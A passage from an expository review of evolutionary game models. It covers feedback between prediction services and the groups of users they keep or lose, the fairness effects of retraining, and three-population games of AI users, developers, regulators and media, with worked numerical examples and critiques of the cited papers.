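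The same paper simulates one decision-maker repeatedly retraining a standard rule on manipulated data. The squared error was 0.27 before people responded to the rule and 3,961 after. It fell to 626 after the first retraining, 8.4 after the second and 4.4 after the third, but took about a hundred rounds to reach 2.1. The robust rule reached 1.94 immediately. With other settings, retraining may not converge. When the researchers assumed manipulation costs twice as high as the true ones and ignored how different behaviors affect each other, the robust rule's error was 10.8, and two retrainings reduced it to 2.5. So a lender that adapts by trial and error can become nearly as accurate as one that looks ahead, but it makes much larger errors along the way.

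The experiment, whose later version is titled *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), supports the assumption that people respond to the incentives in a scoring rule. It doesn't provide evidence on whether people copy each other, because participants who could see the rule also had a calculator in the app that showed what each change in behavior would earn them. They had no need to find out what had worked for others.

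## Prediction services that gain and lose groups of users

Loan applicants change the information a lender sees, but users of a speech recognizer or a recommendation service rarely do anything similar. They keep using the service if it works for them, and perhaps tell their friends, or they stop if it doesn't. When the developer next trains the system, most of the data comes from the people who stayed. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, give the example of voice assistants, which recognize native speakers more reliably than non-native ones. If non-native speakers give up, the developer trains the next version on even fewer of their recordings, and it works worse for the non-native speakers who remain.

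In this kind of feedback the institution is a single learning system, and what evolves is the mix of its users.

### Accuracy as a payoff

Saig and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, turned this loop into an evolutionary game. Divide the users into groups, and let pₖ be the frequency of group k. Each group has its own fixed distribution of cases, where a case is an input together with its correct label. A learning algorithm trains a classifier on data from the current mix of groups. An *evolutionary prediction game* assigns each group the payoff

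Fₖ(p) = the expected accuracy on group k of a classifier trained on the mix p.

The expectation is over the random choice of training data. The shares then follow the replicator equation, so a group's share grows when its accuracy is above the average over all users. The groups affect each other only because they share one classifier. In the terms of the first section, the institution is a sole decision-maker that immediately adopts the best policy for its current users, without planning ahead.

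A group here takes the place of a strategy, but a non-native speaker can't copy a native one. The equation can hold without any copying. Suppose users receive λ predictions per unit of time. After an accurate prediction, a user invites a friend from the same group with probability α, and after any prediction the user leaves with probability β. A group with Nₖ members then grows at the rate

dNₖ/dt = λ(α · accₖ − β)Nₖ,

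where accₖ is its accuracy. Converting numbers into shares gives the replicator equation with payoff λ(α · accₖ − β). The departure term is the same for everyone and cancels, so only differences in accuracy matter.

If α · accₖ is larger than β for every group, all the groups keep growing, but the worst-served group's share of users still falls toward zero. "Extinction" in this model refers to this falling share, which can happen without anyone leaving.

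Saig and Rosenfeld derive the same equation for content producers who imitate more successful formats and for a firm that shifts its advertising budget toward the campaigns that bring in the most revenue. So a "group" can also be a style of video or a marketing campaign.

### A classifier trained once

Suppose a company trains its classifier once and never updates it. Say the accuracy is 0.9 for group A and 0.8 for group B. With p as A's share, the equation is

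dp/dt = 0.1 p(1 − p).

The ratio of A to B grows like e^(0.1t). From an even split, it reaches 99:1 when 0.1t = ln 99, or after about 46 units of time. Average accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.899 over that period although the model never improves, so a company that tracked only the average would see what looked like steady progress.

The length of 46 time units depends on how often users invite friends. If users receive three predictions a day and one accurate prediction in a hundred brings in a friend, 46 units is a little over four years. When accuracies are constant, groups can coexist in the long run only if they are exactly equally accurate.

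### Why optimal retraining drives groups out

Even if a company retrains its classifier to fit its current users, it can end up with only one group of them. Saig and Rosenfeld first consider an ideal learner, which has unlimited data and computing power and always finds the classifier with the highest average accuracy on the current mix of users. They prove that average accuracy then never falls, and that mixed rest points may exist but are all unstable, so a single group remains at every stable rest point. Ecologists call this pattern *competitive exclusion*, in which one species survives when several compete for the same resource.

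The proof is short for two groups. Take any fixed classifier, with accuracy a for group A and b for group B. Its average accuracy is pa + (1 − p)b, which is a straight line when plotted against p. The ideal learner picks the classifier whose line is highest at the current p, so the best achievable average, V(p), runs along the upper edge of all the lines. Such an edge can only bend upward, so V is convex. Its slope at any point is the slope of the line currently on top, a − b, which is also the payoff gap between the groups. Therefore

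dp/dt = p(1 − p)V′(p) and dV/dt = p(1 − p)V′(p)² ≥ 0.

The population always moves uphill on V, so V is a *potential function*, a quantity that the dynamics never decrease. At a mixed rest point the slope of V is zero, which on a convex curve happens only at the bottom. A small disturbance in either direction therefore sends the population uphill to an end of the curve, where only one group is left. With more groups, V is a convex surface over all possible mixes, and its peaks are at the corners.

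A made-up service shows how fast the process is. Its classifier has one setting t between 0 and 1, with accuracy 0.9 − 0.2(1 − t)² for group A and 0.9 − 0.2t² for group B. Average accuracy is highest at t = p, where it is V = 0.9 − 0.2p(1 − p).

| Share of group A | Accuracy for A | Accuracy for B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 70% | 88.2% | 80.2% | 85.8% |
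| 90% | 89.8% | 73.8% | 88.2% |
| 99% | 90.0% | 70.4% | 89.8% |

If group A starts with 51% of users, it reaches 99% after about 55 units of time. If the company had trained the classifier only once, at 51%, the same change would have taken about 1,140 units, because the accuracy gap would have stayed at 0.4 percentage points instead of growing with retraining.

The theorem holds for many dynamics besides the replicator equation, as long as shares tend to move toward higher payoffs and stop changing only where no group could do better. It assumes each group has a different ideal classifier. Groups with the same ideal classifier and the same accuracy can coexist.

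### Imperfect learners can keep groups together

Real learning algorithms have limited data and usually minimize something other than the number of errors. Saig and Rosenfeld constructed examples in which these imperfections make a mixed population stable.

One of them uses the hinge loss, a standard substitute for the error count that penalizes an error more the further the case lies on the wrong side of the boundary. When one label is much more common than the other, a classifier that minimizes the hinge loss with a strong penalty on complexity (*regularization*) tends to misclassify cases with the rare label. In the example, three quarters of group A's cases carry one label and three quarters of group B's carry the other, so training on either group alone puts the boundary in the wrong place. In an even mix of the groups, the labels balance and the classifier makes no errors for either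 group. If A's share grows a little, the boundary shifts into the cases with the label that is rare in A. A's few cases with that label lie closer to the boundary than B's, so A loses more accuracy than B, and the mix returns to even.

The outcome depends on the strength of the regularization. When it is weak, the even mix is unstable and either group can take over. At ten times that strength, the even mix is the only stable outcome. At a hundred times, the even mix and a takeover by either group are all stable, and populations that start with between about 20% and 80% of one group move to the even mix. An engineer would normally tune this setting for accuracy, without knowing that it also affects who will use the service in a few years.

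Another example is a nearest-neighbor classifier, which memorizes mistakes because it gives each new case the label of the most similar training case, even if that label is wrong. Suppose 80% of group A's cases are of a positive type and 20% of a negative type, with the reverse for group B, and a fifth of the labels on each group's common type are wrong at random. If only A uses the service, its accuracy is 74.4%, while a newcomer from B would get 80%. The memorized errors are among the positive cases, which make up four fifths of A's cases but only a fifth of B's. So the rare group always does better, and the even mix is stable. With these proportions, this holds when fewer than 37.5% of those labels are wrong.

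Yet accuracy in the stable even mix is only 73.1%, slightly lower than either group would get alone. Saig and Rosenfeld find that when the classifier instead takes a majority vote among three or five neighbors, the mix is stable and both groups gain from it.

When data is limited, mixing groups can help even if the labels aren't noisy. In another construction, one group's data leaves the position of the boundary uncertain on one side, and the other group's data supplies the missing information. With 100 training cases, the expected error is at least 0.125% for a group on its own and practically zero for an even mix.

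### Experiments with digits and photographs

Saig and Rosenfeld also trained neural networks on real images. They measured the accuracy for each group at various mixes of the groups, and simulated the users in the rest of the feedback loop.

The first experiment used MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Group A had four times as many even digits as group B, and group B had four times as many odd digits as group A. In each group's more common type of digit, a fifth of the labels were changed to the next digit of the same parity, so some 2s became 4s. Even a perfect recognizer could then score only 84%. Over 50 repetitions, the network produced a stable, equal mix of the two groups, with a test accuracy of 80.4%. Its training accuracy was 98.7%, so it had memorized most of the wrong labels, much like the nearest-neighbor classifier.

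The other experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes. Group A had the original pictures and group B their mirror images. Averaged over 20 runs, accuracy was 92.6% when the network served a single group and 93.5% for both groups in an even mix. Mixing helped because the training data was limited and each group's pictures helped the network recognize the other's. But the even mix was unstable. An ideal learner could never produce this combination, because its average accuracy is convex, which makes a mixed rest point the worst mix nearby.

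To keep all the groups using the service, Saig and Rosenfeld propose training as if the mix of users were on the opposite side of the target. If the target is an even split and group A has 60% of users, the company weights the data as though A had 40%. Each of A's cases then counts two thirds as much, and each of B's one and a half times as much. Group B gets more accurate predictions than A and recovers. They prove that, for an ideal learner, this stabilizes any unstable mix that includes all the groups. It also worked with the real network in the CIFAR-10 simulation.

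The correction isn't always in users' interest. In the made-up service above, it would hold both groups at 85%, while without it the winning group could have had 90%. A platform that wants a varied audience might accept that loss, but Saig and Rosenfeld note that a market choosing between video formats may be better off with a single standard.

These experiments show that real networks can produce both kinds of outcome. They don't show how common either outcome is, because the researchers built the groups to complement each other and no actual users stayed or left.

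### Equal accuracy among those who remain

At a mixed rest point of the replicator equation, every group present earns the average payoff. Since the payoff is accuracy, all the remaining groups get equal accuracy, a common definition of fairness ("overall accuracy equality"). Saig and Rosenfeld prove that this equality holds for any learning algorithm.

An auditor who compares accuracy across current users would therefore find no gap, however the service reached that state. In the fixed classifier example, the accuracy gap is 10 percentage points as long as group B has any users. Once they have all left, the auditor can measure only one group, so no gap appears. Saig and Rosenfeld suggest checking whether some groups left earlier whenever a service looks fair.

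An unofficial online summary of *Evolutionary Prediction Games* on PaperNotes describes a simulation with US census data. A classifier predicted the incomes of people from California, New York and Texas, with each state starting with an equal share of users. New York dropped out after about 316 units of time. The accuracy gap between groups fell from about 2 percentage points to 0.2, mainly because New York, the worst-served state, had left.

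Equal accuracy also depends on groups getting the same payoff from the same accuracy. Suppose group A in the fixed-classifier example has a good rival service, which lowers A's payoff by 0.15, to 0.75. B's payoff is 0.8, so B takes over even though the classifier is more accurate for A, and average accuracy falls from 0.85 to 0.8. Saig and Rosenfeld show that competitive exclusion still holds with such offsets, but the average payoff then rises over time instead of the average accuracy.

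### Newcomers who arrive regardless

In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues showed that repeatedly minimizing average error can make an initially fair model unfair, as minority users leave and their group counts for less in training. They proposed minimizing the worst error over all data distributions close to the observed one, which protects a minority without anyone having to identify it. In a text-autocomplete task with real users, this method made minority users more satisfied.

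Their model differs from the replicator equation in one important way. New users keep joining every group however well the service works for them. Zhang and colleagues write such a model as

Nₖ(t + 1) = πₖNₖ(t) + bₖ,

where πₖ is the fraction of group k that stays for another period and bₖ is the number of newcomers.

Newcomers can make a mix stable even with an ideal learner. Suppose that in the made-up service, accuracy is the probability that a user stays another month, and the same number of people join each group every month. At an even split, 85% of users stay and newcomers are 15% of the total. If A gets a small lead in members, 85% of the lead remains after the month's departures and A's improved accuracy adds back 10%, so the lead shrinks by 5% a month. If everyone were 10 percentage points more likely to stay, newcomers would be only 5% of the total, and the lead would grow by 5%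 a month. Saig and Rosenfeld point out that the stability guarantees of Hashimoto and colleagues depend on a strong inflow of newcomers, whereas their own stable mixes need no inflow.

Zhang and colleagues asked whether a group would stop shrinking if the service had to meet a fairness rule, such as equal acceptance rates or equal false positive rates, every time it retrained. Under fairly mild conditions, once a group's share starts to fall, it keeps falling. It can approach zero, but if new users arrive at a constant rate, this happens only if the favored group's retention rate approaches 100%. A rule prevents the decline only if it equalizes whatever makes people stay. If rejected loan applicants don't come back, for example, a rule requiring equal accuracy won't retain a group whose members are rejected more often.

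### Groups that stay but don't qualify

In other models nobody leaves, and decisions affect how many people in each group become qualified for a job or a loan. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) assumes that people invest in a qualification if it raises their chance of acceptance enough to justify the cost. Suppose costs are spread evenly between zero and the value of being accepted. If a test accepts 90% of the qualified people in a group and 20% of the unqualified, 70% of the group will invest. If it accepts only 60% of the qualified people in another group, and still 20% of the unqualified, 40% will invest. The employer then sees fewer qualified people in the second group and may adopt a rule that discourages investment further.

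If some rule could identify every qualified person, all groups would reach the same qualification rate. Otherwise, several long-run outcomes are possible, and using a separate rule for each group can keep the rate low in a group that starts with few qualified members. Subsidizing the cost of qualifying raises the disadvantaged group's rate.

In that model, a gap requires the groups to differ in some way, such as in how well the test works for them. *Unintended Selection* (Raab and Liu, 2021) removes this requirement. Its groups differ only in the share of members who are qualified at the start. People copy successful members of their own group, so each group's qualified share q follows a replicator equation. The institution uses one classifier for everyone and keeps retraining it.

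A gap between groups can last under these equations. With two strategies, the replicator equation implies that a group's log odds of being qualified, ln(q/(1 − q)), change at a rate equal to the payoff difference between being qualified and unqualified. Both groups face the same classifier and hence the same payoff difference, so the ratio of their odds never changes. If 60% of one group and 30% of the other are qualified, the odds are 1.5 and 0.43, a ratio of 3.5. If the groups are equally large and the payoff difference disappears when half of all people are qualified, the groups settle at 65% and 35% qualified and stay there.

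The gap between groups in Raab and Liu's model therefore depends on history, as the size of a neutral cycle does. A temporary program that helped one group qualify would narrow the gap permanently. Raab and Liu also simulated common fairness rules and proposed a feedback controller that permanently removes the gap.

Two later papers study how a decision rule performs after the population has changed. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) derives limits on how unfair a rule can become if the population changes by no more than a given amount, without modeling the cause of the change. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) compares lending rules that put different weights on fairness, judging each on the population it would create. A fairer rule can end up cheaper for the lender as well, if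 accepting people at the lender's break-even point leaves them with better prospects than rejecting them does. In tests on US credit scores where rejections cost the lender nothing, rules with a small weight on fairness were worse than fairer ones for both lender and applicants. But a lender that judges itself on accuracy can also seem to improve because applicants have become less creditworthy, which makes rejecting them less of a mistake, just as a service's average can improve because its worst-served users have left.

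### What data on real users would have to show

The models assume that the accuracy of predictions for a group affects how fast the group grows. To test this, a company would have to vary accuracy at random, for example by giving some users an older version of the model, and count who stays and who invites others. Comparing existing groups isn't enough, because they also differ in income, habits and access to rival services. Populations also change for reasons unrelated to the service. Chen and colleagues used US census data from 2014 and 2018 to show that a classifier trained on the 2014 data could be less accurate and less fair on the 2018 data, even though none of the people had responded to it.

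Such an experiment would need about 15,000 people in each arm to reliably detect a difference between 90% and 89% monthly retention. A difference of this size matters if it persists. Suppose two groups start at equal size with these retention rates, and every ten members bring in one new member of their own group each month. The group with 90% retention stays the same size and the other shrinks by 1% a month, so after three years the split is 59:41 and still widening.

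If the same number of newcomers joins each group regardless of its size, the split settles at about 52:48. So the company also has to record where new users come from. The replicator equation assumes that existing members bring them in, while the model of Hashimoto and colleagues assumes that many arrive independently. Data on shares alone couldn't distinguish the two models in the early months, when their predictions are close, but counts of arrivals and departures for each group could.

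A company can test how its mix of users affects accuracy without waiting for anyone to leave. It can retrain its model on various mixes of its existing data, as Saig and Rosenfeld did with images, and plot each group's accuracy against its share of the training data. The groups will tend to coexist if each gets better accuracy than the other when it is rare. The evolutionary model also assumes that the company trains only on current users' data, so a company that keeps old data would lose accuracy for a shrinking group more slowly than the model predicts.

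Accuracy for people who have left is harder to measure. Their recordings or clicks end when they quit, and the last ones come from the version of the service that drove them away. A company could keep a fixed test set with cases from every group it has served, and report accuracy on it alongside accuracy on current users. In the example of the fixed classifier, average accuracy on a balanced test set would stay at 0.85 while accuracy for current users rose to 0.899.

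## Users, developers and regulators of AI

In the previous section, people could only stay with a service or leave it. When the service is an AI system that could harm them, they may also rely on a regulator to make its developer act safely. But regulators have interests of their own. Alalawi and colleagues modeled users, developers and regulators as three populations and asked when people would end up using safe AI. They published the model in *Applied Mathematics and Computation* in 2025, but the equations and numbers below come from their 2024 preprint.

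### Why regulators cut corners

Each encounter involves one user, one developer and one regulator. The user either trusts the AI system and uses it, or stays away. The developer either follows the safety rules, at an extra cost c, or ignores them. The regulator either enforces the rules properly, at a cost k, or does not. If the user stays away, the user gets nothing and the other two bear only the costs of their choices. If the user trusts the system, the payoffs are as follows.

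| Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | B | P − c | R − k |
| Safe | Cuts corners | B | P − c | R |
| Unsafe | Enforces | wB | P − u | R − k − v |
| Unsafe | Cuts corners | wB | P | R |

B is the benefit of a safe system, P is the developer's revenue, and R is the regulator's income from each adoption, for example from a tax on sales. A developer pays a fine u if a regulator catches it, and imposing the fine costs the regulator v. The number w is the usefulness of an unsafe system relative to a safe one. At w = 0.5 the unsafe system is half as useful, and when w is negative it does more harm than good.

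Let x be the fraction of users who trust, y the fraction of developers who are safe and z the fraction of regulators who enforce. Subtracting one payoff from the other in each population gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x) · B[y + w(1 − y)]

dy/dt = y(1 − y) · (uxz − c)

dz/dt = z(1 − z) · [−k − vx(1 − y)]

A regulator earns less by enforcing the rules than by not enforcing them, whatever users and developers do. It receives R either way, so enforcement only adds costs. The fine doesn't offset these costs, because the developer pays it and the regulator doesn't keep it. Enforcement therefore dies out.

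A larger fine delays the point at which developers abandon safety but doesn't prevent it. Alalawi and colleagues use c = 0.5, k = 0.5 and u = 1.5. With these values, if everyone uses AI, developers do better by being safe as long as more than a third of regulators enforce. If half of regulators enforce at first, the share falls below a third within 1.4 units of time. With a fine ten times as large, the threshold is only one regulator in thirty, but the share falls below that within 6.7 units. Once developers abandon safety, users keep using unsafe AI if w is positive and stop using AI if w is negative.

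### A reward for catching violations

The inspectors in the toy game of the first section gained by catching rule-breakers, whereas these regulators lose by it. Alalawi and colleagues therefore let the government pay a regulator a reward g for every unsafe developer it catches. The regulators' payoff gap becomes

(g − v)x(1 − y) − k.

In their example g − v is 1.5, so if everyone uses AI, regulators do better by enforcing the rules when more than a third of developers are unsafe. This can produce a cycle. Regulators respond to unsafe developers with enforcement, and this makes safety worthwhile for developers. Once most developers are safe, regulators find few violations and stop looking, and unsafe developers return.

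This is the cycle from the first section that Alalawi and colleagues call a limit cycle although it is neutral. With trust set to 1, a simplification they suggest themselves, two equations remain:

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1.5z − 0.5) and dz/dt = z(1 − z)(1 − 1.5y).

The rest point is at y = 2/3 and z = 1/3, where the eigenvalues are ±i/3. Along any path, the logarithm of y²(1 − y)z(1 − z)² changes at the rate

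(2 − 3y)(3z − 1)/2 + (2 − 3y)(1 − 3z)/2 = 0.

The quantity therefore stays constant, so the loops are closed. If half of developers are safe and a third of regulators enforce at the start, the share of safe developers swings between 50% and 81%, and the share of regulators who enforce swings between 19% and 50%. If only 20% of developers are safe at the start, these ranges widen to 20–97% and 3–80%.

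As with the lending cycles, the averages are the same for every loop. Over a full loop, the share of unsafe developers averages k/(g − v) and the share of enforcing regulators averages c/u, both a third here. Doubling the fine would halve average enforcement and leave average safety unchanged. Doubling the net reward would halve the average share of unsafe developers.

If unsafe AI harms users, trust survives only when trusting AI benefits them on average over the loop. With two thirds of developers safe, w must be above −2, meaning that an unsafe system does less than twice as much harm as a safe one does good. Even then, a state with no adoption, safety or enforcement is also stable, so the outcome depends on the starting point. In some simulations by Alalawi and colleagues, trust never became established.

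One might hope that the system could settle where users trust, developers are safe and regulators no longer need to enforce anything. The preprint calls this state stable when unsafe AI harms users and the fine exceeds the cost of safety. Its own Jacobian matrix contradicts this. At this point the eigenvalue for developers is

(1 − 2y)(uxz − c) = −(0 − c) = +c,

because a fine has no effect when no one enforces it. The state is therefore unstable. A developer who drops safety saves c, and unsafe developers grow from a thousandth of the population to half of it in about 14 units of time if regulators stay lax. In a short simulation, the system can seem to have settled.

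The state in which users trust, developers are safe and regulators enforce isn't stable either. Its eigenvalue for regulators is +k, since a regulator with nothing to catch saves k by cutting corners. So a reward for catching violations can't keep all developers safe, because regulators need some violations to earn it.

### Users who look at the regulator first

The other remedy that Alalawi and colleagues propose relies on users. Suppose that everyone knows which regulators do their job, and that users who are willing to trust adopt AI only under a regulator that enforces the rules. This is *conditional trust*. A regulator that cuts corners then loses its income, because nobody uses the systems it oversees. The payoff gaps become

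- users: Bz[y + w(1 − y)]
- developers: uxz − c
- regulators: Rx − k + (g − v)x(1 − y)

When all users trust conditionally, all developers are safe and all regulators enforce, the eigenvalues are −B, c − u and k − R. This state is stable if the fine exceeds the cost of safety (u > c) and the regulator's income from adoption exceeds the cost of regulating (R > k). Stability doesn't require a reward for catching violations. With an income of 4 and a regulation cost of 0.5, k − R is −3.5. If the cost is 5, k − R is +1, and regulators start cutting corners again.

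Alalawi and colleagues simulated populations of 100 users, 100 developers and 100 regulators with a selection strength of 0.1. At the low cost, conditional trust led to safe, widely used AI at every level of reward, whether or not unsafe AI was harmful. The infinite-population equations give a less favourable result. Without a reward, and while all developers are unsafe, regulators benefit from enforcement only if more than a seventh of users are willing to trust.

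Finite populations can get past this obstacle by chance, though it may take many attempts. While no regulator enforces, users who trust conditionally never adopt AI and earn the same as never-users, so conditional trust takes over by chance in 1% of attempts. Enforcement then spreads in about 26% of attempts. Developers must also become safe before users are harmed and leave, which happens about a third of the time if an unsafe system does half as much harm as a safe one does good. Once all three groups behave well, the most likely failure is that developers become unsafe again, which happens in about one in 210,000 attempts.

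At the high regulation cost, conditional trust can make users worse off. If unsafe AI is still somewhat useful, unconditional trusters get wB from it, while conditional trusters get nothing because they wait for enforcement that regulators don't gain from providing. A reward above 1.5 for each violation caught restarts the cycles, because regulators then gain from enforcement only while there are violations to find. If unsafe AI is harmful, neither safety nor trust develops.

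The model also omits users who trust regardless of what the regulator does. Where all regulators enforce, these users do just as well as conditional ones, so their share can grow by chance. Regulators would keep enforcing only while more than k/R of users remained conditional, which is one eighth at the low cost. The model further assumes that information about regulators is free and always correct.

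Alalawi and colleagues conclude that governments should make regulation cheaper, by building their own capacity to test AI systems or by subsidizing capable evaluators, and should help users tell which evaluations are reliable. They also suggest requiring AI companies to pay for the evaluations.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). In the model, a fine deters violations if its size times the chance of enforcement exceeds what a developer saves by ignoring the rules. By this rule, punishing one violation in three at the 3% maximum would deter violations that save a developer less than 1% of turnover.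 The model has no measured value for the cost of enforcement. Unlike the model's regulators, the Commission has no competing regulators to copy and doesn't earn more when more people use AI.

### Journalists as informal regulators

Users need some way to learn whether a product or a regulator is any good. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) replaces the regulator with two kinds of media that users can follow. Careful media investigate developers and are right 90% of the time, but following them costs the user something. Careless media are free and recommend at random. Users who follow no media either always adopt AI or never do.

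In one example, a user gains 0.4 from a safe product, loses 0.8 from an unsafe one, and pays 0.05 to follow careful media. If a fraction y of developers are safe, following careful media yields 0.36y − 0.08(1 − y) − 0.05. This is better than both always adopting and never adopting when between 30% and 88% of developers are safe. Above 88%, always adopting is better because unsafe products are rare.

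A developer earns 0.4 from each adoption and pays 0.2 extra for safety. Only users of careful media treat safe and unsafe developers differently, so safe developers earn more than unsafe ones when over 62.5% of users follow such media. This produces another cycle. As careful media spread, developers become safe. Users then adopt without reading anything, and unsafe developers exploit them until careful media are worth paying for again. These cycles are also neutral once the only users left are those who follow careful media and those who adopt without reading.

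Whether the system cycles or collapses depends on where it starts. With the four kinds of users equally common, it cycled if 50% of developers were safe at the start. If 45% were, it collapsed to a state in which developers made unsafe products and nobody used them. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting points, and 38.6% ended in collapse. That share might differ under the standard replicator equation, because the paper's equations contain an additional factor of 1 minus the strategy's frequency. In simulations of 100 users and 50 developers who occasionally changed strategy at random, the populations consistently escaped from the collapsed state.

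Media outlets have costs and reputations of their own, and Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, made them a fourth population alongside users, developers and regulators. An outlet can pay to investigate or can guess. If a guess is wrong with probability p, investigating pays when

(share of users who follow the media) × p × (reputation gained when right + reputation lost when wrong)

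exceeds its cost. Outlets thus face much the same temptation as regulators. In reality p would also change, because an outlet that calls every product safe is wrong less often as more products become safe.

The outcome depends on whom the outlets investigate. If they report reliably on developers, users avoid unsafe products without a regulator's help, and a regulator who enforces the rules only incurs costs. If they report on regulators, users can withhold adoption when regulators cut corners, which restores conditional trust. Balabanova and colleagues also had language models play the game, a kind of test that the next section covers.

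### Users who check for themselves

The models so far treat each use of AI as a single encounter. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models a user and a developer who meet ten times, and defines trust as checking less often. Each check lowers the user's payoff by m. The table gives a user's average payoff per round when a safe product is worth 4 and an unsafe one −0.8.

| User | With a safe developer | With an unsafe developer |
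|---|---|---|
| Always uses AI, never checks | 4 | −0.8 |
| Never uses AI | 0 | 0 |
| Checks every time, stops using AI after a bad result | 4 − m | −0.08 − m |
| Same, but checks a quarter of the time after three good results in a row | 4 − 0.475m | −0.08 − m |
| Same, but checks a quarter of the time after three bad results in a row | 4 − m | −0.08 − 0.475m |

In this model, regulators are not a population, and unsafe developers face a fixed fine. A developer earns 4 per use and pays 0.5 for safety. With a fine of 0.1, being unsafe earns 0.4 more per round than being safe when the user never checks. But a user who checks leaves an unsafe developer after one round, so being unsafe with that user earns about 3.1 less per round on average. If all other users use AI without checking, safety is therefore more profitable when more than about 11% of users check.

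A few careful users can protect all the others, but they pay for it. Once developers are safe, people who never check earn more, and careful users die out. Bashir and colleagues found three possible stable outcomes:

- Everyone uses safe AI without checking. This is stable if the fine exceeds the cost of safety.
- Nobody uses AI, and it is unsafe. This is stable if unsafe AI does net harm.
- Everyone uses unsafe AI. This is stable if unsafe AI is still of some use and the fine is smaller than the cost of safety.

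If the fine is large enough and unsafe AI is harmful, the first two are both stable. Checking then affects which one the population reaches.

In simulations of the replicator equations with the low fine of 0.1, developers became safe when the checking cost was low. At a checking cost of 0.5, the system cycled between safe and unsafe development. At a cost of 1, users gave up on AI and developers stayed unsafe. Bashir and colleagues connect the cycles to a rest point that exists only if the fine is at least as large as the cost of safety, but here the fine is smaller. The payoffs in the table imply a different rest point, which the paper wrongly rules out, where 89% of users never check and 11% are of the last type in the table, who check less after repeated bad results. At this rest point, 87% of developers are safe if a check costs 0.1, 49% if it costs 0.5 and 20% if it costs 1. These are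 also the averages over loops around the rest point, so lowering the checking cost makes AI safer on average even when it can't stop the cycles.

Bashir and colleagues also simulated users and developers who learn from their own trial and error instead of copying others. At a checking cost of 2, developers became unsafe when 1% of choices were random, but 56% of them stayed safe when 10% were random, presumably because random choices keep some careful users in the population. A real population might get the same protection from people who check because they are curious or believe they should.

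### Governments, firms and misinformation

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance*, apply the three-population approach to AI companies that can publish true or false information. Users decide whether to rely on it, and governments decide whether to regulate. If a fraction y of users rely on AI information and a fraction z of governments regulate, the payoff gap between a truthful firm and an untruthful one is

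y(sales + reputation loss) + z(reward + fine) − cost of being truthful.

Governments in this model gain a fixed benefit when they regulate and suffer a fixed loss when they don't, whatever the firms do. If the benefit and loss together exceed the cost of regulating, governments regulate even when there are no violations to catch. The regulators in Alalawi and colleagues' model have no such fixed incentive.

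The state in which firms are truthful, users rely on them and governments regulate is stable under three conditions. For firms, the sum of sales, reputation loss, reward and fine must exceed the cost of truthfulness. For users, the value of true information plus the loss from ignoring it must exceed the cost of using it. For governments, the benefits of regulating must exceed its cost. Regulation alone does not guarantee truthfulness. In one simulation, truthfulness costs 20 but the four incentives add up to only 8, and false information persists although all governments regulate and all users rely on it.

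Li and colleagues conclude that neither regulation nor market incentives can curb misinformation alone, but the conditions in their model don't support such a strong claim. If sales and reputation are worth more than the cost of truthfulness, the combination of truthful firms and trusting users is stable without any regulation. If the reward and fine together exceed that cost, firms are truthful even when nobody relies on them. The model adds these incentives together, so one large incentive can replace several small ones.

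The model also assumes that false information brings in no sales, even when users believe it. If false information sold as well as the truth, sales would cancel out of the payoff difference between truthful and untruthful firms, as revenue does in the model of Alalawi and colleagues. Only reputation, rewards and fines would then favor truthful firms. Assuming equal sales seems more realistic for some kinds of false content.

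### Assumed payoffs and many rest points

All these models use assumed payoffs. No one measured what an audit costs a regulator or how much an unsafe product harms its users, and different values can lead to a different outcome. Even with fixed payoffs, the outcome may depend on where the populations start. Li and colleagues begin most of their simulations with each population split evenly between strategies, so those simulations show only one outcome even when several are stable.

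Song, Duong and Han (2026), in *Equilibrium Statistics and Stability in Random Two-Population and Three-Population Evolutionary Games*, generated a million games with random payoffs to measure how often a game has more than one stable rest point. With three populations and two strategies each, a game has between 8 and 27 rest points, including the eight states in which each population uses a single strategy. At least two rest points were stable in 41% of these games, compared with 35% of games with two populations. About 57% of the three-population games had exactly one stable rest point, and 1% had none. Only about 1% had a stable rest point where all three populations used a mix of strategies.

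These percentages don't carry over directly to AI regulation. Song and colleagues let individuals meet in pairs, including pairs from the same population, whereas in the model of Alalawi and colleagues, three individuals meet, one from each population. The percentages also depend on which quantities are drawn at random. With two populations, 22% of games had a rest point where both are mixed when Song and colleagues drew the payoffs at random, but only 8% did when they drew the coefficients of the equations. Still, a modeler who reports a single path from a single starting point has probably not described everything the model can do.

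Balabanova and colleagues reply that good data on the effects of different regulations don't exist yet, and that AI may have changed by the time they do. They use models to compare mechanisms and predict how people and organizations might react to each. Alalawi and colleagues present their models as a way to see what policymakers must assume to believe that a form of regulation will work, and they call for tests against real-world evidence.

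This defense is convincing for results that hold for all payoffs of a given kind. In the baseline model, for example, regulators cut corners at any fine and any positive cost of regulating. The defense is weaker for results that depend on particular numbers or starting points, such as the finding that media fail in 38.6% of populations. It also doesn't justify the models' structural assumptions, such as the assumption that regulators earn money when people adopt AI.

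In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) note that most models of AI development assume a race in which the winner takes most of the market, although open and proprietary AI models may coexist and companies may share safety tests. They also ask how public scandals change developers' incentives, and when users' trust speeds up or slows down a risky race.

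Some of the missing numbers would be easy to collect. Conditional trust depends on whether an auditor earns more from adoption than a proper audit costs, and audit firms know both amounts.

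## An AI race played by people and governance games played by language models

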